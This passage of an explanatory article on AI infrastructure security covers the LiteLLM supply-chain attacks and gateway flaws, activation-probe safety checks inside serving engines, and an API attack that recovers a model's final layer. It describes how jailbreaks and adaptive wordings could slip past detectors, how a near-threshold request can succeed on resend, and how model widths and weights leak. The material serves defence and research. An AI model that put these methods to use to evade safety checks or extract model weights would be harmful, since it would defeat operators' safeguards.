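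LiteLLM replaced the stolen credentials and released nothing new until 30 March, when it had rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments. It also moved to temporary publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images so that users could verify their origin. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a further rule that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release.

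### Ordinary flaws in the gateway's code

After March the company also brought in auditors and started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. The two reports that received the most attention came from Check Point, which published its findings on 13 October.

The flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that a user with read-only access could reach administrator functions and change the gateway's core configuration. That user could then read files on the server, replace the administrators' credentials and make the gateway run outside code. An intruder could presumably also switch off the guardrails.

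The other flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let a user redirect the gateway's outbound requests to a different server. The gateway attaches a vendor's key to such requests, so whoever ran that server would receive the key. TechRadar reports severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the missing check and 5.3 for the redirection. The second score seems low for a flaw that exposes the keys the gateway is supposed to protect, but these scores do not reflect how much a particular company's keys are worth.

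An attacker needed an account for either one, but that is less reassuring for a gateway than for most internal software, because a gateway works best when everyone has an account. One careless or dishonest employee, or one stolen virtual key, might have been enough for an attack.

Check Point tells users to run version 1.83.9 or later. LiteLLM says it fixed the missing permission check in 1.83.0, and by late April it was recommending 1.83.10. The fixes were about six months old when the news appeared, and a company that had updated since the spring was safe from both flaws. Some companies may not know they need to update, because other platforms and internal tools often include LiteLLM.

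Neither flaw has much to do with language models. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, an application security company, calls them "familiar application security failures" in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026). LiteLLM fixed other flaws of this kind during the year. One let attackers tamper with database queries through the code that verifies keys, and two let people bypass authentication in certain configurations. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) counts at least six catalogued flaws in 2026 and notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists two of them as exploited. Tetrate is a competitor, but anyone can check its count because both catalogues are public.

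LiteLLM probably has more flaws. A reference monitor should be small enough to verify, and LiteLLM is far too large because it translates requests for 140 providers and manages accounts, budgets and plug-ins.

### October: a signed release with malware inside

Eight days after Check Point's report, LiteLLM's own pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company released its root cause analysis on 23 October. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which quotes the analysis, traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file was exposed in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental service. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

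The platform could propose code changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep their source. It did this with a token that belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, when it should have had its own account with few permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take this token, which gave access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then ran jobs in the build system that sent out the system's secrets, including the tokens of two more engineers.

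The office laptop might still have stopped the attack, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The change allowed any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

IT-Administrator reports that the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection on the release code and change the build instructions. The pipeline then took its source from the repository "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm", built the package and signed it. The attacker also deleted the build records. The official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who inspected only that would have found nothing wrong.

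Users who verified the signature would have found nothing wrong either, because a signature from the pipeline shows that the pipeline produced the file, which was true. But Help Net Security reports that the build records for the Docker image contained the name of the false repository. A program that compared this name with the expected one could have rejected the image, though a person might easily have missed the hyphen.

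On 30 October the company published a second post, *What we are changing after October 21*, about why its work after March had not prevented this. In March the thieves had a publishing credential and bypassed the pipeline, so LiteLLM made it much harder to publish outside the pipeline. The sequence of events suggests that this left the pipeline itself as the target, and that a few engineers' GitHub tokens were enough to operate it once the laptop rule was relaxed.

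On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed the tokens had a different origin. It thought someone had broken into one of its internal gateways and found them in the logs, since Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. The company later said that parts of its first account were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, a gateway that logs complete responses may store credentials that nobody meant to send through it.

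The malicious package stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the Docker images were available until 14:20. This time the official image did not protect its users, because any system that fetched the tag "latest", which points to the newest version, received the malware. Several security firms spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but removing it took more than an hour and a half.

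Like version 1.82.8, the package ran its code whenever Python started. It also tried to read the vendor keys in the gateway's database. About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. Criminals with such access can run models at the victim's expense.

The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times before PyPI blocked it, according to figures cited by the cloud security firm Wiz. News reports put the number of affected users in the tens of thousands. The true number could be lower, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day, but the download count also leaves out people who got the malware through Docker.

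Sources disagree on how often LiteLLM is downloaded. TechRadar, TecnoAndroid and ITPro give between 90 and 97 million downloads a month, and Help Net Security's figure of about 23 million a week is roughly the same. Palmer gives almost 100,000 a month. At that rate, if downloads were spread evenly, PyPI would have delivered only about 230 copies during the attack, so Palmer's figure is almost certainly too low by a factor of a thousand. At 92 million a month, PyPI would have delivered about 215,000 copies of all versions together, nearly a quarter of them the malicious version. Many of the rest would probably have been pinned versions.

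### What would have limited the damage

If a company keeps its keys in separate applications, a break-in at one exposes only that application's keys. But this separation protects against a supply-chain attack only if the applications also use different software or update at different times. LiteLLM is also a library that programmers can build into each application, and the malware collected every credential it could find on a machine, whether or not a gateway was running there. Forty applications that all installed the same bad release would have had their keys stolen too.

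Failures can also spread through a gateway. In September, a LiteLLM change sent the records of failed requests through a function that hides credentials. When a vendor kept failing while a supporting database was down, those records grew until one process used 61 GB of memory, and thousands of requests from one large customer failed.

A gateway is probably still the better choice for a company with dozens of applications and several vendors, for the reasons PayPal's engineers gave. A company with two applications and one vendor gains little from a gateway and has to defend another valuable system. Any gateway needs as much protection as a password vault, but many companies have probably secured theirs only as they would a developer tool.

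Pinning versions is the easiest remedy. A company that had pinned its LiteLLM version would have avoided both malicious releases, as long as it pinned Docker images by their digest, a fingerprint of the contents, instead of by a tag that someone can point to a different image. LiteLLM could have avoided the March attack by pinning Trivy. But a company that never updates its pinned version keeps the old flaws, including the two that Check Point reported. After March, FutureSearch began staying a release or two behind, and it later ran into a billing fault that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks before FutureSearch deployed the older version.

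A short waiting period resolves most of this conflict. Both malicious releases disappeared within hours, so a company that waited a day before installing anything new would have avoided both. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages their own pipeline uses. Urgent security fixes are the exception. LiteLLM warns that attackers can now use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before most users have updated. In November it opened a private registry that distributes the most serious fixes before they become public. Registry users can update early, but people on the public version remain vulnerable for longer without knowing it.

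Short-lived keys would have stopped the October attack at its first step. The master key was public for 136 days before the attacker used it, so one that expired after a month would no longer have worked. Temporary publishing credentials would also have made the March theft much less useful. Short-lived keys help the gateway's customers less, because malware that stays on a machine can steal the next key too. The October package installed a program that checked for new instructions every hour.

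Separating the parts of the release system would probably have prevented the March attack, since a scanner in its own environment could not have read the publishing credentials. The parts were separate by October, but this did not prevent that month's attack because the owner's token could change the rules for all of them. The final approval has to depend on something that no GitHub token can alter, such as a physical device. In November LiteLLM also stopped signing its releases with a stored key, so attackers can no longer steal one. This would not have helped in October, when the pipeline signed the malware in the normal way.

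An independent log might have exposed the October attacker in time, though it would not have blocked either release. Eleven days passed between the theft of the owner's token and the malicious release. If GitHub's activity records had gone to a separate system with alerts, someone might have noticed an owner's account running unfamiliar jobs, and the attacker could not have deleted that copy. According to LiteLLM's *v1.99.0* release notes, audit logging is now on by default for companies with an enterprise licence. But whoever takes over a gateway may be able to alter the records it keeps, so customers should also send a copy, without the keys, to a separate system.

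None of these measures would have fixed the missing permission check. Check Point recommends testing whether limited roles actually restrict users, which any company can do with a read-only account.

A firewall like Bonn's would have helped in all three cases. A gateway needs to contact only its model vendors and a few internal systems. If the network had blocked every other destination, the malware could not have sent what it stole directly to the attackers' domains, and a redirected request would have failed before it delivered a key. The malicious packages also ran on developers' laptops and build servers, where the rule is harder to apply because those machines have to reach much more of the internet.

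## Language Model Security Modules: checks inside the serving engine

The guardrails in a gateway such as LiteLLM can check only the prompt and the answer. An organisation that runs its own serving engine, as the Bonn hospital does, can also check the numbers the model computes in between, which sometimes reveal a harmful request that looks innocent as text. In *LMSM*, published in August 2026 and revised in November, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe Language Model Security Modules, a design for building these checks into the engine.

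The main reason to put checks inside the serving engine is to catch disguised requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training mostly covers plain text in common languages, although models can also read rarer languages and encodings such as Base64, which turns a sentence into seemingly random letters and digits. A text filter may also miss requests written in these forms. But the model has to work out what a request means before it can answer, so the subject may still show up in the model's internal numbers.

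### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A single activation rarely means much, but combinations of activations often reflect what the text is about.

A probe is a small classifier that reads these lists. To build one for cybercrime, an operator runs the model on harmful and harmless examples, records the activations at one layer and fits a weight for each number. Zhang's group fitted 15 probes, one for each kind of harm, to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with four billion weights. Each probe rescales every activation $x_j$ by its usual mean $\mu_j$ and spread $\sigma_j$, and then computes a margin:

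$$m=b+\sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

A positive margin puts the text on the harmful side of the boundary, and a larger margin puts it further from the boundary.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without examples of harm. It learns to represent each list of activations as a mixture of a few features from a very large set, and to rebuild the original list from that mixture. Many features turn out to respond to a recognisable topic. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts what one part of a layer will compute from the list instead of rebuilding the list. Researchers publish both kinds for anyone to use. The autoencoder that Zhang's group used for Google's Gemma-3-4B has 262,144 features, and the transcoder for Qwen3-4B has 163,840. The group's rules use just 15 features from each, which keeps the amount of computation small.

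In *vLLM Hook v0*, Ko and Chen (2026) explain that vLLM gives programmers little access to a running model's internal states, which rules out, for example, detecting hostile prompts from the model's attention patterns. Their plug-in provides that access. However, Zhang and colleagues observe that such tools supply measurements but leave other code to decide whether to withhold an answer and to carry that out. Each new detector then tends to come with its own thresholds, logic and method of blocking text.

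### From activation to decision

Linux had a similar problem because administrators wanted different access rules, and nobody wanted to rewrite the kernel for each set. Linux Security Modules solved this by defining fixed points where the kernel must check an operation before going ahead. At each point, the kernel calls a replaceable module, such as SELinux or AppArmor, and enforces its decision. Zhang's group copied this arrangement, a reference monitor with exchangeable rules, for language models.

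One of their examples is a telehealth service that local law forbids from giving individual patients dosage instructions. The developer never trained the model to withhold these instructions, so the operator fits a probe on examples of dosage advice and installs it. A patient then asks how many tablets to take.

While the model generates an answer, a component called the backend reads the activations at the chosen layer and turns them into evidence, a number such as the probe's margin. A rule compares the evidence with a threshold. The policy specifies which rules are active, when to evaluate them and what happens if one triggers. A release gate holds the answer until the required checks have finished, then either releases it or replaces it with a fixed reply. If a better detector for dosage advice becomes available, the operator can swap the backend and set new thresholds without changing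 the gate.

Rules can refuse or stop a request, but they cannot grant permission or cancel another rule. Adding a rule can therefore only make the system stricter, so operators don't have to worry that it weakens existing rules. For each intervention, the system records the rule, the evidence, the threshold and the token at which it happened, so an administrator can trace a complaint to the rule that caused it.

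Zhang and colleagues built two policies around the probes. Checkpoint evaluates them once, after 64 tokens of output, using evidence from the prompt and from two blocks of 32 tokens. Anytime evaluates them after every token and acts the first time a margin crosses its threshold, typically after 14 tokens. Checkpoint takes less compute but ignores everything after token 64. An answer can also end before token 64, so the operator has to choose in advance whether to release or refuse such answers.

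In these tests, Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, so token 64 probably fell within the reasoning most of the time. Checking this early makes some sense because the model has already read the request and started to respond to it. But Checkpoint would miss a response that started out harmless and became harmful at token 300.

The prototype holds back the whole response until the model has finished. At the Bonn server's speed of about 25 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would appear all at once after about 23 seconds, instead of starting to appear after three. The design would allow text to appear sooner, since a token needs to wait only for the checks that cover it. With Checkpoint, text could start to appear after token 64, which would add about two and a half seconds to the initial three-second wait. With Anytime, a later refusal could not retract tokens the user had already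 seen.

### Two users in one batch

A serving engine processes many users' requests at once in a batch, roughly a table with one row per request, and adds one token at a time to each row. When an answer ends, the engine gives its row to another request, and it may move a running request to a different row to fill a gap. The activations come out in row order, without labels showing which request each row belongs to.

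Say Anna asks for a bread recipe in row 1 while Ben, in row 2, asks how to break into a house. A detector scores each of Anna's tokens 0.1 and each of Ben's 0.9, and a rule refuses any request whose average over 64 tokens is above 0.5. Anna's answer ends after 40 tokens, and the engine moves Ben to row 1. If the system stores scores by row, it now averages 40 of Anna's tokens with 24 of Ben's:

$$\frac{40\times0.1+24\times0.9}{64}=0.4.$$

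Ben gets his instructions. Meanwhile, Clara asks for a soup recipe and is assigned row 2, which still holds Ben's 40 scores. After 24 of her own tokens, the row's average is 0.6 and the system refuses her request.

The first of the design's three requirements is therefore that evidence stays with its request. The system stores evidence under the request's identifier, starts with an empty record when the engine admits the request, and deletes the record when the request ends. To measure the effect of this requirement, Zhang and colleagues stored the evidence by row instead and stopped clearing it for new requests, leaving the detectors and rules unchanged. They sent 852 prompts twice each. Under Anytime, 904 of the 1,704 decisions changed, and the system released 878 responses to prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, that the policy otherwise refused. The engine's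 normal shuffling of rows was enough to cause these failures, without anyone trying to exploit the fault.

With both safeguards in place, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request in 37,488 runs. Some decisions still depended on which other requests were in the batch, because a graphics processor can round numbers slightly differently when different requests share it. Under the engine's default settings, two copies of the same prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs with the probe policies. An attacker whose request is close to the threshold could therefore sometimes succeed by resending it unchanged. In a mode that removes the effect, all 5,964 pairs matched, but that mode works for Qwen3-4B and not for Gemma-3-4B.

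### Checks that really run

Some of the optimizations that make a serving engine faster can skip a check without warning. For instance, vLLM records GPU operations once and then replays them without running the Python code around them. A check in that code would stop running, but the engine would still produce answers. Engines also reuse stored computation from earlier prompts and split long prompts into pieces, so a check may never receive the tokens it needs.

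The second requirement is that every check the policy declares actually runs and leaves a record. Zhang's group put the step that copies the activations inside the recorded series, so each replay repeats it. The copy carries a step number, and an out-of-date number shows that the copy did not happen. The system also tests the engine's configuration before starting and does not start if the configuration is unsupported. For each request, it records whether the declared observations and evaluations took place.

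Under the Checkpoint policy, those records also revealed the fault in the row experiment. Ben's record would have shown that 40 of his 64 tokens had no observation, so the system would have refused him. The Anytime policy had no check that detected the fault.

The third requirement is that the outcome of the checks determines what the gate releases. If a check failed to run, the gate sends the fixed refusal, as PayPal's gateway does when one of its access checks breaks. If the answer ended before a check was due, the gate does what the operator chose in advance. Otherwise, it applies the policy's decision. Zhang and colleagues tested this by disabling the copying step for 384 requests and dropping a single observation from each of 32 others. In all 416 cases, the user would have received only the refusal. The startup test also rejected all 11 unsupported configurations they tried.

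### The cost in speed

Every version of the system kept at least 96.4% of vLLM's normal throughput with the engine's usual optimisations on, running on a single Nvidia H100 with up to 128 requests at once. The integrations that other designs need reduced throughput more. Switching off the optimisations that interfere with ordinary monitoring code reduced it to between 81% and 85% of normal, and running the check as a Python add-on reduced it to between 35% and 49%. Evaluating the published features on the CPU reduced it to 22% with the transcoder and 17% with the autoencoder, because the GPU had to wait for each value.

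At these rates, a service that needs 10 graphics processors without checks would need 11 with Zhang's design and about 59 with the slowest alternative. The slowdown should matter less for bigger models, since the checks stay about the same size while the model's work grows. On Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights, a policy of the same structure kept 98.6% to 99.4% of normal throughput, though those runs used made-up probe values and measured only speed.

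The prototype does not support models spread over several processors, so it could not have worked with Bonn's pilot model, which ran across eight. A company that buys a model's outputs from a vendor cannot use it either, because the company has no access to the activations. Vendors can build such checks themselves, and Zhang and colleagues cite production systems that already run activation probes at scale.

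### How much harm the probes catch

For the main tests, Zhang's group ran Qwen3-4B first with enforcement off and then with each policy. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the released responses as harmful or safe. StrongREJECT is a smaller set of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains requests that use tricks to get past a model's safety training. XSTest uses 250 safe requests to check whether they are wrongly blocked.

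| Test | No enforcement | Checkpoint | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful responses | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful responses | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| XSTest, refusals of safe requests | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Checkpoint performs better overall, even though Anytime checks every token. Anytime has far more chances to cross a threshold by accident, which may be why it refuses more legitimate requests.

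The WildJailbreak result deserves the most caution because the group fitted the probes and their thresholds on that benchmark's training examples. The test prompts were not among those examples, but they came from the same collection and use similar tricks. The group used no HarmBench examples for fitting, so the HarmBench result is better evidence that the probes work on unfamiliar requests. On the 224 HarmBench prompts about behaviours that did not come up during development, the rate of harmful responses fell from 36.2% to 2.2%.

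The absolute numbers depend a good deal on the judge. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of the unprotected responses as harmful and 8.4% of those that Checkpoint released. That is still a large reduction, but an operator who quoted 3.3% as the share of attacks that succeed would be choosing the judge that gave the lower rate.

An operator could also run Llama Guard 3 outside the engine as an output filter. Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with Checkpoint, using a different judge so that Llama Guard 3 would not be used to evaluate itself. Checkpoint released harmful responses to 1.7% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 3.3% for the filter, and added less than half as much time. However, it refused 3.1% of XSTest requests, compared with 1.1% for the filter. Using both reduced harmful responses to 0.5%, which means the filter caught about 70% of those Checkpoint missed. That is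 probably a smaller share than the filter catches alone, so the two seem to miss some of the same requests. They still complement each other well, and running both took hardly longer than running the filter alone.

The published tools gave more mixed results. Although nobody had trained them for safety, seven of the eight rules built on them for categories of harm fired most often on their own category. The transcoder's cybercrime rule cut harmful responses to cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%. On Gemma-3-4B, the autoencoder's rule for chemical and biological harm cut harmful responses only from 46.3% to 25.9%, and its cybercrime and misinformation rules each fired on 9% of the safe XSTest requests. Two more rules for each model covered requests for the text of books and songs, and together they blocked 94% to 97% of those requests. Neither model was likely to reproduce the texts accurately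 anyway, so these rules are more useful to a company that wants to forbid such requests than to one worried that the model will reproduce the text.

Such variation makes it important to test a rule before relying on it. The published tools make this easy because each of their rules depends only on the highest value its features reach. An operator can run the model once with enforcement off, save those values, and then work out what any combination of rules would have blocked.

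### A rare harm and a common mistake

Because honest requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, even a 3% error rate can mean many wrongly refused requests. At the HarmBench and XSTest rates for Checkpoint, if 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the unprotected model would give about 39 harmful answers and the protected one about three, so the system would prevent about 36. It would also refuse an additional 2.3% of the 99,900 honest requests, which is about 2,300 requests, or roughly 64 for every harmful answer prevented.

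The balance changes with the share of harmful requests. If that share is $q$, the number of harmful answers prevented equals the number of extra false refusals when

$$0.361\,q=0.023\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q\approx6\%$. A service under sustained attack might reach that level, but a hospital's report assistant almost certainly would not. The two kinds of error also differ in weight. Sixty-four irritated users may be a fair price for keeping one person from learning how to make a nerve agent, and a poor one for suppressing an insulting limerick. An operator can act on this by switching on only the rules for the most serious harms.

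XSTest's requests are safe but deliberately resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Checkpoint intervened only slightly less often on ordinary requests. It intervened on 2.2% of a sample of 3,042, which would still mean about 2,200 interventions in the example above. None of the interventions in the sample involved its school mathematics problems or programming tasks, and almost all involved open-ended requests. The rate for open-ended requests alone, like the claims handler's request for a draft letter, must therefore be higher than 2.2%.

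### Enforcing a decision and getting it right

Zhang and colleagues separate two claims that a buyer could easily confuse. The first is that the engine applies the policy to the right request and releases nothing until the policy allows it, and the second is that the policy recognises harm. The first can be true without the second, because the engine also enforces the policy's wrong decisions. Correct enforcement is well supported, because the complete system kept every request's evidence separate and refused every request whose observations the researchers had disabled or dropped. The support for accurate detection is an average over fixed prompts on two small models, which gives little indication of how well the policy would detect harm with a different model, language or kind of user.

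Zhang's group also excludes several attacks and assumes that the operator, the engine, the model and the detectors are all trustworthy. The gate runs in the same process as the engine it controls, whereas hardware separates the Linux kernel from ordinary programs. If a poisoned release like LiteLLM's reached the engine, the malicious code could switch off the gate or read answers before they reached it. The group suggests moving the gate into trusted hardware but has not built this.

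Attacks on the serving system itself, such as recovering another customer's prompt from a shared cache, are also out of scope. The detection tests used single prompts, so they did not measure detection in conversations where someone spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

The most important exclusion is the attacker who adapts to a particular detector. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B and its transcoder, and Zhang's group have published their code, so an attacker can look for wordings that get a harmful answer without strongly activating the features the detector monitors. The operator's probes and thresholds are harder to study because they can stay private, though an attacker may learn something about them from which requests the service refuses. The group accept that such attacks can work. They suggest running several different detectors together, but say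 nobody yet knows whether this makes the attacks take more effort.

### What a proof about modules covers

Test prompts cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Cryptographers deal with this by proving that anyone who can break a system can also break one of its parts or solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. In March 2026, Villa and colleagues at Microsoft Research and three universities applied this method to modular AI systems.

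The condition $\varphi$ is true when a result is acceptable for a given prompt and its context. A system is $p$-complete if honest use produces an acceptable result with probability at least $p$. Security is defined by a game in which an attacker tries to make the system produce an unacceptable result. Depending on the game, the attacker may be able to choose the prompt, plant text in the context, inspect the weights or tamper with the training data. The attacker's advantage is how much their chance of winning exceeds the ordinary failure rate of $1-p$. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

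Next they split the condition in two, for example into "harmless" and "helpful". A "creative" model generates a result that should be helpful, and a "boring" model checks whether it is harmless. If the boring model rejects the result, the user gets an empty reply. In Zhang's system, Qwen3-4B is the creative model and the probes serve as the boring one.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the highest probabilities with which an attacker can make each part fail, including its ordinary mistakes. The theorem then bounds the failure probability $f$ of the whole:

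$$f\le f_1+f_2.$$

The proof converts an attack on the whole system into an attack on each of its parts. Whenever the original attack succeeds, at least one of the converted attacks also succeeds. If the best attacks make one part fail 1% of the time and the other 2%, no attack of the same kind can make the whole system fail more than 3% of the time.

The parts here have different jobs, and a failure in either one spoils the result, so their failure rates are added. If two independent filters did the same job, their miss rates would be multiplied instead, because a harmful request would have to get past both. The theorem's bound on the total failure rate holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it loosens as the number of parts grows. A system with 15 conditions, each failing at most 1% of the time, could fail up to 15% of the time.

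The theorem's main assumption is that both parts are already secure, so it does not show how to make a secure detector out of an insecure one. It also gives no way to measure $f_1$. Checkpoint's 3.3% is not a substitute, because it is an average over prompts written in advance, and $f_1$ has to hold against the best attacker with the stated powers. Cryptographers can define signature forgery exactly, but no program can compute $\varphi$, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, because being useful or harmless depends on people's judgement.

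The proof, which is only a sketch, also seems to assume that an empty reply is acceptable whenever the boring model was right to reject the original. Otherwise, both parts could work perfectly and the user would still get nothing useful, which would count as a failure in the game. The assumption is natural for a system that aims only to avoid harm, but harder to accept for one that also promises to be helpful.

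Two further conditions fit Zhang's system poorly. Villa's group expect the boring model to be about as complex as the creative one, and they cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that this may be unavoidable, but a probe is only a single weighted sum. That may be enough because the large model has already done the difficult part of interpreting the request, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The group's games also exclude attackers who can see only part of the model's internals. In the combined system, that includes anyone who has downloaded Qwen3-4B but has never seen the operator's probes.

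Villa and colleagues prove a second result that helps to explain why permissions belong in a separate module. Imagine a classifier trained on $n$ pictures of cats and dogs, with a training method so private that an attacker who inspects the finished model can barely tell whether any one picture carried the right label or the wrong one. Now swap the labels one at a time. Each swap changes the model very little, yet after $n$ swaps it should call every cat a dog. If $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's best advantage over guessing, the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed

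$$\tfrac12+n\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, as cryptographers would want, the classifier does little better than a coin toss. The limit disappears quickly as privacy weakens. With 1,000 pictures and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the formula allows any accuracy. A useful model must reveal some of what it learned. Villa's group recommend keeping private data out of the training set or putting it in a separately tuned model that only authorised people can query. The second option is the idea behind IBM's adapters.

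The theorem about modules also assumes that the boring model examines the same result that the user will receive. On paper, this only requires putting the right variable in the right place, but a busy serving engine needs request identifiers, cleared records and a gate. When Zhang's group removed the first two, the engine released Ben's answer because Anna's bread recipe had passed the check.

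## Recovering part of a model through its programming interface

An answer that passes all the checks described so far can still reveal something about the model, especially if numbers come with it. In 2023 several companies sold access to private language models through programming interfaces (APIs) that returned such numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover one layer of weights from unpublished OpenAI models. Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces before the paper came out, so the attack no longer works in its original form, but the algebra behind it still applies to most language models.

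### Five scores from two numbers

To choose the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

The logits come from the model's last layer. Everything before that layer condenses the prompt into a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token:

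$$z=Wh.$$

The width is usually far smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

A toy model with five tokens and $d=2$ shows what follows from this:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\4\\5\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A second prompt, with $h=(1,3)$, produces the logits $(1,3,4,-1,5)$. A third prompt, with $h=(5,-1)$, produces $(5,-1,4,11,-7)$, which is twice the first set of logits minus the second. Every later prompt also produces logits that are a combination of the first two sets, because any pair of numbers is some combination of $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and multiplying by $W$ preserves that combination.

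Someone who sees only the logits can work out the model's width. In all three answers, the third score is the sum of the first two, the fourth is twice the first minus the second, and the fifth is twice the second minus the first. Two scores determine all five, so the width must be two.

For a real model, put the logits from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the corresponding lists as the columns of $H$. Then $Z=WH$. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. For the toy model's three answers it is two. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. Since $W$ has only $d$ columns,

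$$\operatorname{rank}(Z)\le\operatorname{rank}(W)\le d.$$

The rank reaches $d$ with enough varied prompts, provided that no column of $W$ is redundant. An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting outputs until the rank stops rising.

Computers round their numbers, so real columns are never exact combinations of one another. Carlini's group instead calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. They first tested this on six open models whose widths they could look up. Five of the estimates were off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

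### Why the rest of the model stays hidden

The same outputs also contain the last layer, but not in a unique form. For any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $G$,

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h).$$

With $G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the toy model's fourth row changes from $(2,-1)$ to $(2,1)$ and the first prompt's $h$ changes from $(3,1)$ to $(2,1)$. All five logits stay the same, including the fourth, which is still 5. The attacker never sees $h$, so they cannot distinguish $W$ from $WG$, however many prompts they send.

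A full set of outputs would leave only $G$ undetermined, and $G$ is small compared with the last layer. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 101,000 tokens, so its last layer contains about 156 million numbers, while $G$ contains 2.4 million, or 1.5% as many.

The rank argument fails at the first nonlinear step in the earlier layers, because there the output of a combination is no longer the combination of the outputs. The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), asks whether the attack could extend to a whole model and answers "Probably not." The last layer accounts for about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, and it cannot generate text without the layers that compute $h$. A competitor would probably find the width more interesting than the layer itself, because it hints at the model's total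 size.

### Five OpenAI models

Carlini's group attacked production models only with the owner's prior consent, which limited them to five OpenAI models. The costs below are what OpenAI charged, or would have charged, for the queries.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
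| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the group not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The paper states at one point that the full layer attack worked on all five models, but the more precise notes to its results state that the group did not run it on the last three, to protect their weights.

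For ada and babbage, the researchers could compare the recovered layer with the real one. They calculated the $G$ that best aligned the two and measured the remaining error, which was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02. $G$ has far too few numbers to make an unrelated layer fit this closely. The researchers then deleted the data.

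Owners of private models rarely do this kind of check on an attack, and an independent attempt from the same month shows why it matters. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs would only raise the count, and from that they inferred about seven billion active weights. But babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 is not a power of two, and neither are several LLaMA widths, so the measured upper limit deserves more confidence than the guess.

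Later work studied what it would take to reduce the uncertainty in $G$. Most models normalise $h$ just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape reveals more about the layer. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered this shape for a model with one million weights and a width of 64. For larger models, they estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

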